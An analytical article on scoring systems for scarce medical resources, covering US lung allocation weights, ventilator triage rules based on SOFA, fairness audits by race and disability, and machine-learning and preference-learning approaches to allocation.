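| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
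| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Weights like these show how much of one factor offsets another. Points for predicted survival after a transplant rise in a straight line up to five years, so each predicted year is worth about 4.7 points. Having once donated an organ is also worth 4.7 points, and registering before the age of 18 is worth as much as four predicted years.

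The rating for urgency follows a curve:

Rating = (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

*d* is the number of days the patient is expected to live without a transplant, out of the next 365. A patient expected to live the full year gets 0%, and one expected to die at once gets 100%. Someone expected to live half the year gets 17%. A straight line would give 50%, which is worth eight more points. The designers chose the curve to separate the most urgent patients, who may die before another offer comes. HRSA states that the shape of a scale can come from data or from value judgments, and this curve seems to rest on both.

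### Where the lung weights came from

OPTN ran several rounds of revealed preference analyses, which infer weights from the choices people make (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*). These produced weights of 15% for the biological attributes and 20% for patient access, which means priority for children and past donors. The adopted policy gave patient access 25%, so the analyses did not determine the final weights.

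The lung committee wanted more evidence before it set the weights for urgency, survival and distance, so Valapour and colleagues simulated the system under different combinations. According to Consult QD's *Revising the US Lung Allocation System to Improve Patient Access to Transplant*, transplants per patient-year rose most when distance had a weight of 10% and urgency and survival counted equally. The 2023 policy uses the same proportions. Committee members could also try out weights themselves. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) presented a dashboard that reordered the candidates whenever a weight changed.

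When the committee made urgency and survival equal, it was also deciding how many extra transplants would justify passing over a sicker patient.

Publishing weights commits planners to them in a way that bedside judgment does not. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) observe that emergency doctors weigh urgency against outcome without having to write down numbers. They argue that software set to give urgency 70% and survival 30% is less likely than a person to drift towards some other balance. This advantage depends on people following the software's list, and they often did not when allocating lungs.

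### The lung score since 2023

Deaths on the lung waiting list have fallen from 11.2% to 4.1%, and from 34.5% to 6.5% among the most urgent 5% of patients, according to MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation*. These figures do not support the headline's claim that the 2023 score cut deaths by 75%. The overall fall is 63%, measured against the system used before 2017, which put local patients first. Wider sharing began in 2017, so some of the improvement probably came before the new weights.

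The new system at first gave patients with blood type O too few points. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every other type can accept type O lungs too. The old groups had protected type O patients by putting candidates with the donor's own blood type first. After the groups were removed, type O patients' transplant rate fell unexpectedly, and OPTN raised their points in September 2023. Planners who agreed completely on the aims could still have chosen the wrong number, and the error showed up in transplant data.

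The next change was more contentious. In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of list order, and the rise coincided with the new score. OPTN's board responded in November with an emergency change meant to simplify placement by favouring nearby hospitals. It raised the weight for closeness from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion.

The board also replaced the distance scale, which increased the effect of distance far more than the new weight did. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points. Raising the weight on the old scale would have widened it only to about 1.9, so the table of weights doesn't show most of the change. To make up for the extra 600 miles, a candidate used to need about three more months of predicted survival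 after a transplant and now needs almost two more years.

OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, objected in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They wrote that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points for predicted survival and may need lungs from far away, and that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wanted the old weights back or, if closeness kept its 15%, for the five points to come entirely from children's priority.

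The board faced a serious problem, because weights have no effect on lungs that staff place outside the list. But an anonymous transplant physician commented that out-of-order placements had already fallen to their earlier level under closer scrutiny. If so, enforcing the existing order might have been enough. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

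OPTN (2021) described lungs as the first organ to move to this kind of score. Kidneys and livers do not seem to have followed by November 2025, since the board's order covered every active policy with a weight for closeness but listed amendments only to the lung policy.

### Comparing rules on the same patients

Researchers can apply triage rules that hospitals have never used to old patient records and see who would have been refused care. Wunsch and colleagues compared New York's guidelines with White and Lo's using records of ventilator patients in 208 hospitals. Agreement on who belonged in the lowest priority group was only 0.20 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. New York's guidelines gave the lowest priority to 1,434 admissions that White and Lo's gave the highest, and the reverse happened for 580.

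All these patients had received ventilators, so the records show how many patients survived among those the rules would have refused. In New York's lowest-priority group, 38.6% survived to leave hospital, compared with 56.2% in White and Lo's. New York's rule looks better at finding patients who would die even with treatment, which is its aim. White and Lo's framework also counts long-term illness, so survival to discharge is an incomplete test of it. *Clarification of Triage Scoring Criteria* notes that the study used only two of the framework's four components.

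Michielsen, De laet and colleagues found similar survival in Belgium when they applied three sets of triage criteria to every patient admitted to a 31-bed unit in Antwerp during the first wave of COVID-19 (*A retrospective evaluation of three ethical triage tools*, 2022). Depending on the tool, survival was 44% to 55% among patients it would have refused and 71% to 74% among those it would have admitted. They concluded that the tools freed beds but did not accurately separate survivors from non-survivors.

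That criticism is fair when someone presents refusal as a finding of futility, but it is weaker against using the tools when beds are scarce. If two patients need one bed and both would die without it, giving it to the one with a 72% chance of survival rather than the one with a 50% chance still saves more lives on average. The tools did better for COVID-19 patients on ventilators, as no more than 20% of those marked for refusal survived.

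Cut-offs can also make a rule too coarse. New York's three bands put 86% of the 3,707 Rochester admissions simulated by Herington and colleagues in the top band. If two of the 3,707 competed for one ventilator, they would fall in the same band about three times in four, and the rule would choose between them by lot. This helps explain why New York's rule saved fewer lives than ranking by the exact SOFA score, which gave 23 levels. Patients in the top band survived 76% of the time, against 56% in the middle band, so the score did help predict survival. In the simulation, treating everyone in a band alike led to three or four more deaths per thousand patients.

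*Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a simulation using intensive care records from Germany's fourth wave, found that rules using scores saved the most patients, while lotteries and first come, first served saved the fewest. Following Germany's new triage law also led to some of the lowest survival rates.

### Letting a computer choose the cut-offs

Once a committee has settled on an aim, a computer can search for the cut-offs that serve it best. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) did this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, using the records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators at the Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the team simulated shortages.

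They used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each decision point a patient is in some state, such as a SOFA score of 9 and rising. The doctor gives or withholds the ventilator, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability estimated mostly from the records. Each final outcome has a penalty. The algorithm starts from the end of treatment and works backwards, choosing the action with the lowest expected penalty at each stage.

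The best policy found this way may be too complicated for anyone to follow or debate. The team therefore limited each stage to a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The simplest resulting policy uses only the SOFA score. Patients who score 11 or above do not get a ventilator, and patients already on one lose it if they score 10 or above on review. In the simulation, these rules apply only when ventilators have run out.

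| Rule, with 180 ventilators | Average deaths among 807 patients |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 |
| New York | 582.9 |
| Readable rule using SOFA | 574.1 |
| Best SOFA policy, without the limit to short trees | 568.5 |

With enough ventilators, 543 patients died. New York's rule added about 40 deaths to that total, and the readable rule added about 31. The readable rule led to five or six more deaths than the more complicated policy, a difference some hospitals might accept to have a rule they can explain to families.

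New York's rule did little better than order of arrival because many of the patients it refused at first assessment would have survived with treatment. More than 40% of them would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33% of all the patients. After patients had been on a ventilator for two days, all the rules were better at identifying who would die. This supports giving more patients a trial of ventilation and withdrawing treatment later, although many clinicians find withdrawing treatment harder than withholding it.

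Before the algorithm learned anything, Grand-Clément and colleagues had fixed:

- the aim, which was to minimise deaths;
- the cost of each outcome, 100 for a death and 1 for a survival;
- a 10% increase in cost for each further stage on a ventilator;
- an adjustment for patients who lose or never get a ventilator, which divides the cost of their death by 1.5 and multiplies the cost of their survival by 1.5;
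- the decision points, at 0, 48 and 120 hours, which they took from New York's guidelines;
- the facts about a patient that the rule could use;
- the chance that a patient without a ventilator would die, which the records could not reveal because doctors had not refused anyone.

The adjustment represents the shortage, because the model evaluates one patient at a time and has no data on who else is waiting. It can act as a hidden cut-off. For a patient who would certainly die if refused, the penalty for refusal is 100/1.5, or about 67. If the risk of death on the ventilator is *q*, the penalty for treatment is 100*q* + (1 − *q*). Ignoring the extra penalty for time, refusal has the lower penalty once *q* exceeds 66%. If the team had divided by 1.2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would have been 83%.

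The team tested many values and found that the number of deaths changed little as long as they weighted a death far more heavily than a survival. A planner who shares their aim of preventing deaths therefore does not need to get the exact weights right. The finding does not help a planner with a different aim, because every version they tested was designed to prevent deaths.

The researchers chose their inputs partly on ethical grounds. They computed separate rules with and without age and other illnesses, noting that diabetes, for example, is more common in communities with worse access to care. Adding other illnesses and demographic facts to SOFA saved no more lives, so a hospital could apparently leave them out without losing more patients.

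Adding age alone made the results worse, whereas in Rochester a rule based only on age saved the most lives. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that age may predict COVID-19 deaths poorly, but the survivors in their own data were significantly younger. They also suggest, more convincingly, that splitting 807 patients by age as well as SOFA left too few in each state for reliable estimates. This result is weak evidence for leaving age out of a triage rule, because a larger dataset might reverse it.

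The same method could serve other aims. Designers can add a term for fairness between groups to the costs, and Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest life-years as a goal for later work. To use life-years, someone would have to replace the single cost of 100 with one that depends on how many years each patient loses. They would have to decide whether the death of a 30-year-old should count five times as much as that of a 75-year-old, twice as much, or the same.

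## Checking how a tool treats different groups

A tool can forecast well and apply its rule exactly, yet still serve some groups of patients worse than others. An audit looks for this by dividing patients into groups, such as by race, sex or disability, and comparing the results. The complaint that the UK liver scheme disadvantaged younger patients came from a comparison of this kind. Auditors mostly compare three things:

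- *Calibration* is the match between predictions and outcomes. If a tool gives some patients a 20% risk of death, about 20% of them should die, whichever group they belong to.
- *Error rates* count mistakes, such as the share of patients who would have survived with treatment but whom the tool would refuse.
- *Selection rates* are the shares of each group that get the treatment.

A hospital can calculate selection rates at any time. The other two measures are hard to check once a tool is in use, because nobody learns whether a refused patient would have survived with treatment. Auditors therefore tend to use records from times when there was enough treatment for everyone.

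### Why the measures conflict

In this invented example, 200 patients need a ventilator, only 120 are free, and every patient who goes without dies. Groups X and Y have 100 patients each. A tool sorts patients into two risk levels, a 20% or a 70% chance of dying even on a ventilator, and its forecasts are accurate for both groups. Group X has 80 patients at the lower risk and 20 at the higher. Group Y has 40 at the lower risk and 60 at the higher, perhaps because its members have had worse health care for years. The hospital gives the ventilators to the 120 lower-risk patients.

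| Measure | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on a ventilator among patients with a predicted risk of 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths on a ventilator among patients with a predicted risk of 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who get a ventilator | 80% | 40% |
| Refusals among patients whom a ventilator would save | 9% (6 of 70) | 36% (18 of 50) |
| Ventilators given to patients who would die anyway | 53% (16 of 30) | 16% (8 of 50) |

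The tool is perfectly calibrated, but its error rates and selection rates differ widely between the groups. The hospital would have to give each group 60 ventilators to equalise selection rates. Twenty patients in X with an 80% chance of survival would lose theirs to twenty in Y with a 30% chance, and the expected number of survivors would fall from 96 to 86. To equalise the rate at which patients who could have lived are refused, the hospital would have to move about 16 ventilators, and the expected number of survivors would fall by about eight.

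Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They asked for calibration in each group and two further conditions: people who turn out to have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Suppose that a share *p* of a group dies, that those who die had an average score of *x*, and that those who survive had an average score of *y*. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*:

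*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

This rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p* × (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups, *p* must be the same too, unless *y* is 0 and *x* is 1. So a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal death rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof also applies to a doctor who estimates risks without a computer.

The theorem grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones, and defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the two sides were measuring different things. Around the same time, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for tools that only sort people into high and low risk. If a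 high-risk label is equally reliable in two groups but the predicted outcome is more common in one, the groups' false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both match unless the tool is perfect.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on the standard for allocating care. Someone who wants to save the most lives needs calibration above all, because a miscalibrated score sends ventilators to the wrong patients. Someone who wants equal access will look at selection rates. Error rates matter most to someone who thinks everyone a ventilator would save has an equal claim to one, whatever their group.

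For medicine, Grote and Keeling favour the philosopher Deborah Hellman's "error ratio parity", a version of the error-rate measure that requires the harms from errors to be distributed fairly, even if the error rates differ. They admit that someone must then decide how bad each kind of error is. This is awkward in triage because a wrongly refused patient dies, while a wasted ventilator harms the next patient in the queue, who may belong to another group.

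### Race and the SOFA score

Most American triage plans rely on the SOFA score for organ failure, so researchers have asked whether a given score means the same thing for Black and White patients. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) sorted 111,885 ICU stays by 95,549 patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 into the bands of three published triage systems. These are the results for New York's bands.

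| SOFA score | Share of White patients' stays | Share of Black patients' stays | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 (highest priority) | 83.0% | 82.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 8 to 11 | 13.1% | 13.5% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| 12 or more (lowest priority) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The score made Black patients in the top band look sicker than they were. They died less often than White patients in the same band, and their odds of death were 30% lower after adjustment for differences between hospitals. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find almost nothing wrong.

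To estimate the harm, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed for those who qualified for treatment to have the same adjusted odds of death as White patients who qualified. In a shortage so severe that only the top band got care, another 9.0% of Black patients' stays would have qualified under New York's bands and another 15.6% under Pennsylvania's stricter ones.

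The larger figure probably overstates how many Black patients would lose a place to someone with a worse outlook. The extra patients came from Pennsylvania's second band, where 10.9% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients in the top band. Including them made the averages match, but a Black patient with a score of 7 may still have had a worse outlook than a White patient with a score of 5.

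Part of the problem seems to be creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients with equally good kidney function. In *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) also found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and that leaving creatinine out reduced the error. Age is another part of the problem, since the Black patients in Miller's data were almost eight years younger on average, but adding age to SOFA helps only a little. In the St Louis hospitals studied in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients' episodes of life support would end in death, SOFA with age predicted 13.4%, and the actual figure was 12.0%.

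*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other ICU scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic patients.

A Boston study found almost the reverse pattern, with acceptable calibration but unequal priority. In April and May 2020, six hospitals scored their ICU patients in case ventilators ran out, but they never did. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 498 patients with complete scores. The Massachusetts system added points for SOFA to points for long-term illness or short life expectancy. It put 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The score predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients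 (AUROC 0.76 and 0.78, respectively).

The team then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients on ventilators. If only the highest priority group had kept their ventilators, 76 patients who in fact survived would have died: 18 of the 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 of the 203 others (29%). A lottery for the same number of ventilators would have caused 88 such deaths, with no consistent benefit to any racial group.

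The Boston numbers are so small that the main difference would not have been statistically significant with one fewer Black patient in the lowest group. Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, found no difference in priority between Black and White patients when they applied a similar score to 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals. But they did not compare survival, so they could not have detected the kind of error that Miller and colleagues found. In the Rochester simulation by Herington and colleagues, most of the triage protocols favoured Black and Hispanic patients. Under a rule that put younger age bands first, 60% of Black patients, 65% of Hispanic patients and 47% of White patients received ventilators.

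Whether a protocol ranks Black patients lower varies by hospital, depending on who is ill there and how old they are. The evidence that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk of death is more consistent. Fixing the score would correct that error, but it would not help patients whom an accurate score ranks lower because they are sicker.

### Correcting for disadvantage

Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2021), in *Rationing, racism and justice*, argued that "colourblind" triage rules, such as a binding directive from New Jersey, are unjust to Black patients. They cited data showing average SOFA scores of 9.2 for Black patients and 7.5 for White patients, according to NYU DSS's summary of the article, *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*. They proposed six ways to improve such rules, including corrections for disadvantage, and wanted every triage policy to require monitoring of its effects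 on different groups. They thought the rules were worth revising even if no hospital ever had to ration ventilators, because of the message the guidance sends.

New Jersey had modelled its rules on a framework by Douglas White and Bernard Lo. In their reply, *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources*, White and Lo (2022) supported the aim but said that Schmidt and colleagues had described only half of the framework. It considered the chance of survival and near-term prognosis, but it also gave priority to frontline essential workers and younger patients. White and Lo expected these last two criteria to reduce racial disparities, and they objected that Schmidt and colleagues had no evidence that the rules would "compound disadvantage for black patients".

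In their reply, *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance* (2022), Schmidt and colleagues agreed that planners should keep reassessing how triage rules affect equity, but maintained that new evidence strengthened the case for revising the rules.

The Rochester figures support White and Lo on age, at least where age decides the order. In the University of Pittsburgh's model policy, age only breaks ties, so its effect depends on how often patients tie. Giving younger patients priority also would not correct a SOFA score that overstates a Black patient's risk.

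The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. In *Point*, one half of a published debate, White, Lo and Peek argued that triage based only on the chance of leaving hospital alive seems equitable but would widen existing disparities. The University of Pittsburgh policy names equitable access as a main goal alongside saving lives, and its one-point deduction for people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods serves that goal.

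One objection is that such corrections lead to more deaths. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a patient from one of those neighbourhoods with a 40% risk of death can tie with a patient from elsewhere whose risk is 10%. If both would die without the bed, giving it to the first patient in ten such ties would lead to three more deaths, on average, than giving it to the second. Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022), in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, ask whether the arguments for affirmative action in education and employment also apply to medicine. One difference is that a rejected student can apply elsewhere, while a patient refused a ventilator may die within a day.

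Defenders of a correction reply that it causes no extra deaths if it removes an error. Where SOFA exaggerates Black patients' risk, correcting it sends ventilators to people who are more likely to survive than their scores indicate. If the score is accurate, defenders have to accept some extra deaths. They argue that racism helped make these patients sicker, and that ranking them lower for it harms them again. Riviello and colleagues suggest combining a severity score with a weight for equity, which might keep most of the score's life-saving value.

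These two justifications call for different corrections. An adjustment for SOFA's error should depend on the size of the error, and better data could eventually make it unnecessary. A correction for injustice would still apply even if every forecast were perfect, and its size is a moral choice. It also has to reach the right people, and a deduction based on neighbourhood might have missed many of the Black patients in Boston's lowest-priority group, because patients from socially vulnerable areas there did not have significantly worse priority scores than others.

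Miller and colleagues mention a reserve system as an alternative. A hospital could set aside 20 of its 120 ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and rank patients by prognosis within each pool. People could then see exactly how many ventilators the policy had reallocated, though the system would not avoid the loss of life.

### A ventilator model with a fairness term

Designers can build a fairness measure into what a model learns instead of correcting a score afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones bring higher numerical rewards.

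Each simulated day, the model starts from a *state*: the medical condition of each patient in a bed, who is already on a ventilator, and running totals of how many Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. For each new patient, it estimates how much better the future would be if that patient got a ventilator, taking the other patients into account. It gives the free ventilators to the patients for whom the estimated improvement is largest. In the main version, nobody loses a ventilator once they have it.

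The *reward* has three parts. The model gains a point for each patient who leaves alive and loses one for each who dies or goes without a ventilator. It pays a small charge for each ventilator in use. It also pays a fairness penalty:

Penalty = λ × Σ *pₖ* × log(*pₖ* / *qₖ*)

Here *pₖ* is group *k*'s share of the patients who needed a ventilator, and *qₖ* is its share of those who got one. The sum is zero when the shares match. For groups X and Y above, it would be about 0.06. With λ at 1,000, the value the researchers chose, an imbalance of that size would subtract 59 points from the model's score every day, while a survivor adds one point.

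The data came from 11,773 ICU admissions of patients on ventilators in one American health system between March 2020 and January 2023. The researchers trained the model on the earlier admissions and tested it on 5,271 later ones, with 40 ventilators for a peak demand of 85. The survival figures below are percentages of the number who would have survived without a shortage. The parity ratio is the lowest chance any group had of getting a ventilator divided by the highest.

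| Rule | Survival | Parity ratio | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| SOFA in three bands | 80.9% | 92.4% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Model without the fairness term | 84.8% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
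| Model with the fairness term | 85.4% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The fairness term nearly closed the gap between Black and White patients, and survival rose slightly. That rise is probably due to chance or imperfect training, since a model without the term could have produced the same allocations. Li and colleagues also tried other values of λ. Raising it improved parity without reducing survival up to a point, after which survival fell. At a million, the model balanced the groups but gave little weight to who would survive.

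Equal access required little trade-off here partly because the groups had similar chances of survival. Between 24% and 28% of each group died. These rates are nearly equal, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem makes an exception for groups with equal rates. In a hospital where the groups differed as much as X and Y, the turning point would come sooner.

It is less clear why the model without the fairness term gave Black patients the fewest ventilators, since they had the lowest death rate of the four groups. They stayed on ventilators longer than White patients, an average of 5.9 days against 4.3, so treating them used more of a scarce supply. But Hispanic patients stayed on even longer, at 6.5 days, and 82% of them got a ventilator.

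Li and colleagues decided that their fairness term would promote equal selection rates rather than equal error rates, and that it would cover four racial and ethnic groups. It did not protect the roughly 775 patients who belonged to none of those groups. By stopping at the turning point, the researchers also decided to pursue equal access only as long as it did not lead to more deaths. Someone who agrees with Schmidt and colleagues about injustice might go past that point and accept some additional deaths for more equal access.

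Letting the model move ventilators between patients each day had a larger effect on survival, raising it to 90.5% and the parity ratio to 98.5%. The researchers left it to doctors and other stakeholders to decide whether hospitals should do this.

To reduce the penalty, the model has to use race or something closely linked with it. *Age and Saving Lives* argues that, for practical, political and legal reasons, triage scores cannot use a patient's race, and that designers should fix the underlying forecast instead.

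### Disability

Researchers have audited triage scores for race far more than for disability, though disabled people raised similar objections. On 7 April 2020, Massachusetts published rules that counted a patient's other illnesses against them. People protested that this would harm disabled people and racial minorities, and within two weeks the state replaced the list of illnesses with a doctor's estimate of life expectancy.

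The new version no longer penalised a diagnosis as such, but it allowed doctors' assumptions about life with a disability more influence. In Riviello and colleagues' data, 8% of patients had the maximum points for long-term illness under the old version and 16% under the new one. The two versions were applied to different patients, so the revision may not have caused the rise. The study compared patients by race, ethnicity and neighbourhood but not by disability, so it could not show whether the reform helped the disabled people who had asked for it.

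SOFA can also count a lasting disability as a new organ failure. It scores brain function using the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points to their SOFA score. If their other organs account for 6 points, their total is 8 instead of 6, and New York's rules would move them from the highest priority group to the middle one. Scoring patients against their usual condition would avoid this error.

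Some disabilities reduce the chance of surviving intensive care, and a well-calibrated score would still rank patients with those disabilities lower. A planner who wants to save the most lives would accept that ranking, but one who wants equal access might not, as with race.

Choosing the groups is harder for disability. Deafness has no obvious effect on survival in intensive care and advanced lung disease has a large one, so an average for "disabled patients" could hide large errors in both directions. Separate groups may be too small to test, but Li and colleagues' records included 1,091 patients with paralysis of one side of the body or of the legs, more than twice the number of Asian patients. The model could use the paralysis to predict survival, but the fairness term did not include it.

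Race and disability also overlap. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20% of Black patients' stays involved a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients'. The Miami policy added two points for end-stage kidney disease to the points for SOFA, which already counts high creatinine, so a patient on long-term dialysis could lose priority twice for the same kidney failure.

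## Learning a standard from people's choices

Committees usually choose a standard and then write it into a score, as Miami's planners did when they set points for kidney disease. Designers could instead try to infer a standard from people's decisions about particular patients. The tool would then copy the pattern in those decisions, and people wouldn't have to agree on a theory of justice first.

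In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for learning a standard from people's choices. Ethicists support many moral theories, and it is hard to justify programming one into a computer instead of another. Even an agreed theory may be too vague to program. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues add that a tool trained on past decisions avoids the difficult question of how to weight each factor, because it learns the weights people have used in practice.

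### From choices to weights

Researchers call this approach preference learning. They usually describe two patients who need the same organ, ask people who should get it, and repeat the question with many other pairs. A computer then finds the weights for the patients' characteristics that make people's answers most likely.

Suppose the patients differ only in how many years of life they would gain and how many children they have. A simple model gives each patient a score:

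Score = *a* × years gained + *b* × children

The predicted chance that someone chooses the first patient over the second depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

Chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the fitted weights are 0.1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, a childless patient who would gain 20 years scores 2.0, and a parent of one who would gain 10 years scores 1.5. The model predicts that the person would choose the first patient 62% of the time. It can make the same calculation for patients the person has never considered. The weights also imply that one child counts as much as five years of life, a trade-off the person may never have stated or thought about.

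### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie, and Freedman and colleagues used public judgements to break those ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about patients should affect priority and which should not. Age was mentioned most, 80 times as a fact that should count and 10 times as one that should not, though the question had given age as an example. Health affected by behaviour, such as drinking, came second, and general health came third. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 pairs, which took seven minutes on average. The researchers used these choices to fit a weight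 to each patient, so that the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of the two.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
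| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These weights measure how widely people agreed, not how strongly they felt. The model predicts that 81% of answers would favour the first patient over the second, but that does not make the first patient's life four times as important. The distinction mattered little here, because weights that kept the same order but were almost equal produced nearly the same matches.

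In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients got a kidney with or without the weights. With the weights, the most favoured kind of patient got one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

The designers, not the public, chose the main standard in this system, which was that the software should always arrange as many transplants as possible. The learned weights applied only after that standard was met. Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use the weights more widely, because nobody had told them whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend these weights for a real exchange.

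### Doctors' decisions about life support

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, applied a similar method to intensive care. They invited 75 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 took part: 26 intensive care specialists and 10 fellows training in the specialty. Each doctor read 25 invented cases and chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it.

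The cases varied in 12 criteria that a group of doctors had selected beforehand, including age, frailty, expected damage to five organ systems, and whether the patient or family would accept future disability. Each 15-year increase in age cut the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it to about a sixth. If the patient or family would probably find the disability unacceptable, the odds fell to about one twenty-seventh.

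The model scored 0.25 on McFadden's ρ², a measure of fit on which 0 means doing no better than treating the three options as equally likely and 1 means predicting every choice with certainty. Thoral and colleagues call 0.25 a good fit. Their figures imply that the model typically gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. It would probably do worse with new doctors, because the team measured its fit on the same choices they had used to fit it.

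The doctors who planned the study expected a patient's remaining length of stay to matter, but it had no significant effect. The cases did not mention pressure on beds, which would make length of stay matter much more. The weights therefore describe when doctors think life support is no longer right for a patient, so a hospital that used them to ration beds would be applying them to a question the doctors had not answered.

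Thoral and colleagues turned the model into a web page that shows a doctor what percentage of colleagues would make each choice. They show percentages instead of a recommendation partly to avoid reinforcing the majority's opinion. Four members of the team own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the technology.

### Training on clinical ethics cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program trained to advise whether a treatment should go ahead. A user enters 20 facts about the case. The program passes them through a small network in which each point has a readable label, such as "autonomy", and each connection has a weight. It outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it).

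To set the weights, a computer started with random values, kept those that produced results closest to the answers treated as correct, combined and varied them, and repeated the process. Those answers came from 69 cases in published collections on clinical ethics. Where a collection gave no answer, the team's own ethicists supplied the one they thought an ethics committee would most likely reach. METHAD's results matched these answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of those held back for testing.

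An early version of the program favoured treatment too strongly for competent patients who had refused it, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. The team reduced the problem by adding more cases in which the patient's choice decided the matter. The ethicists could recognise and correct the mistake only because they already had a view about refusing treatment.

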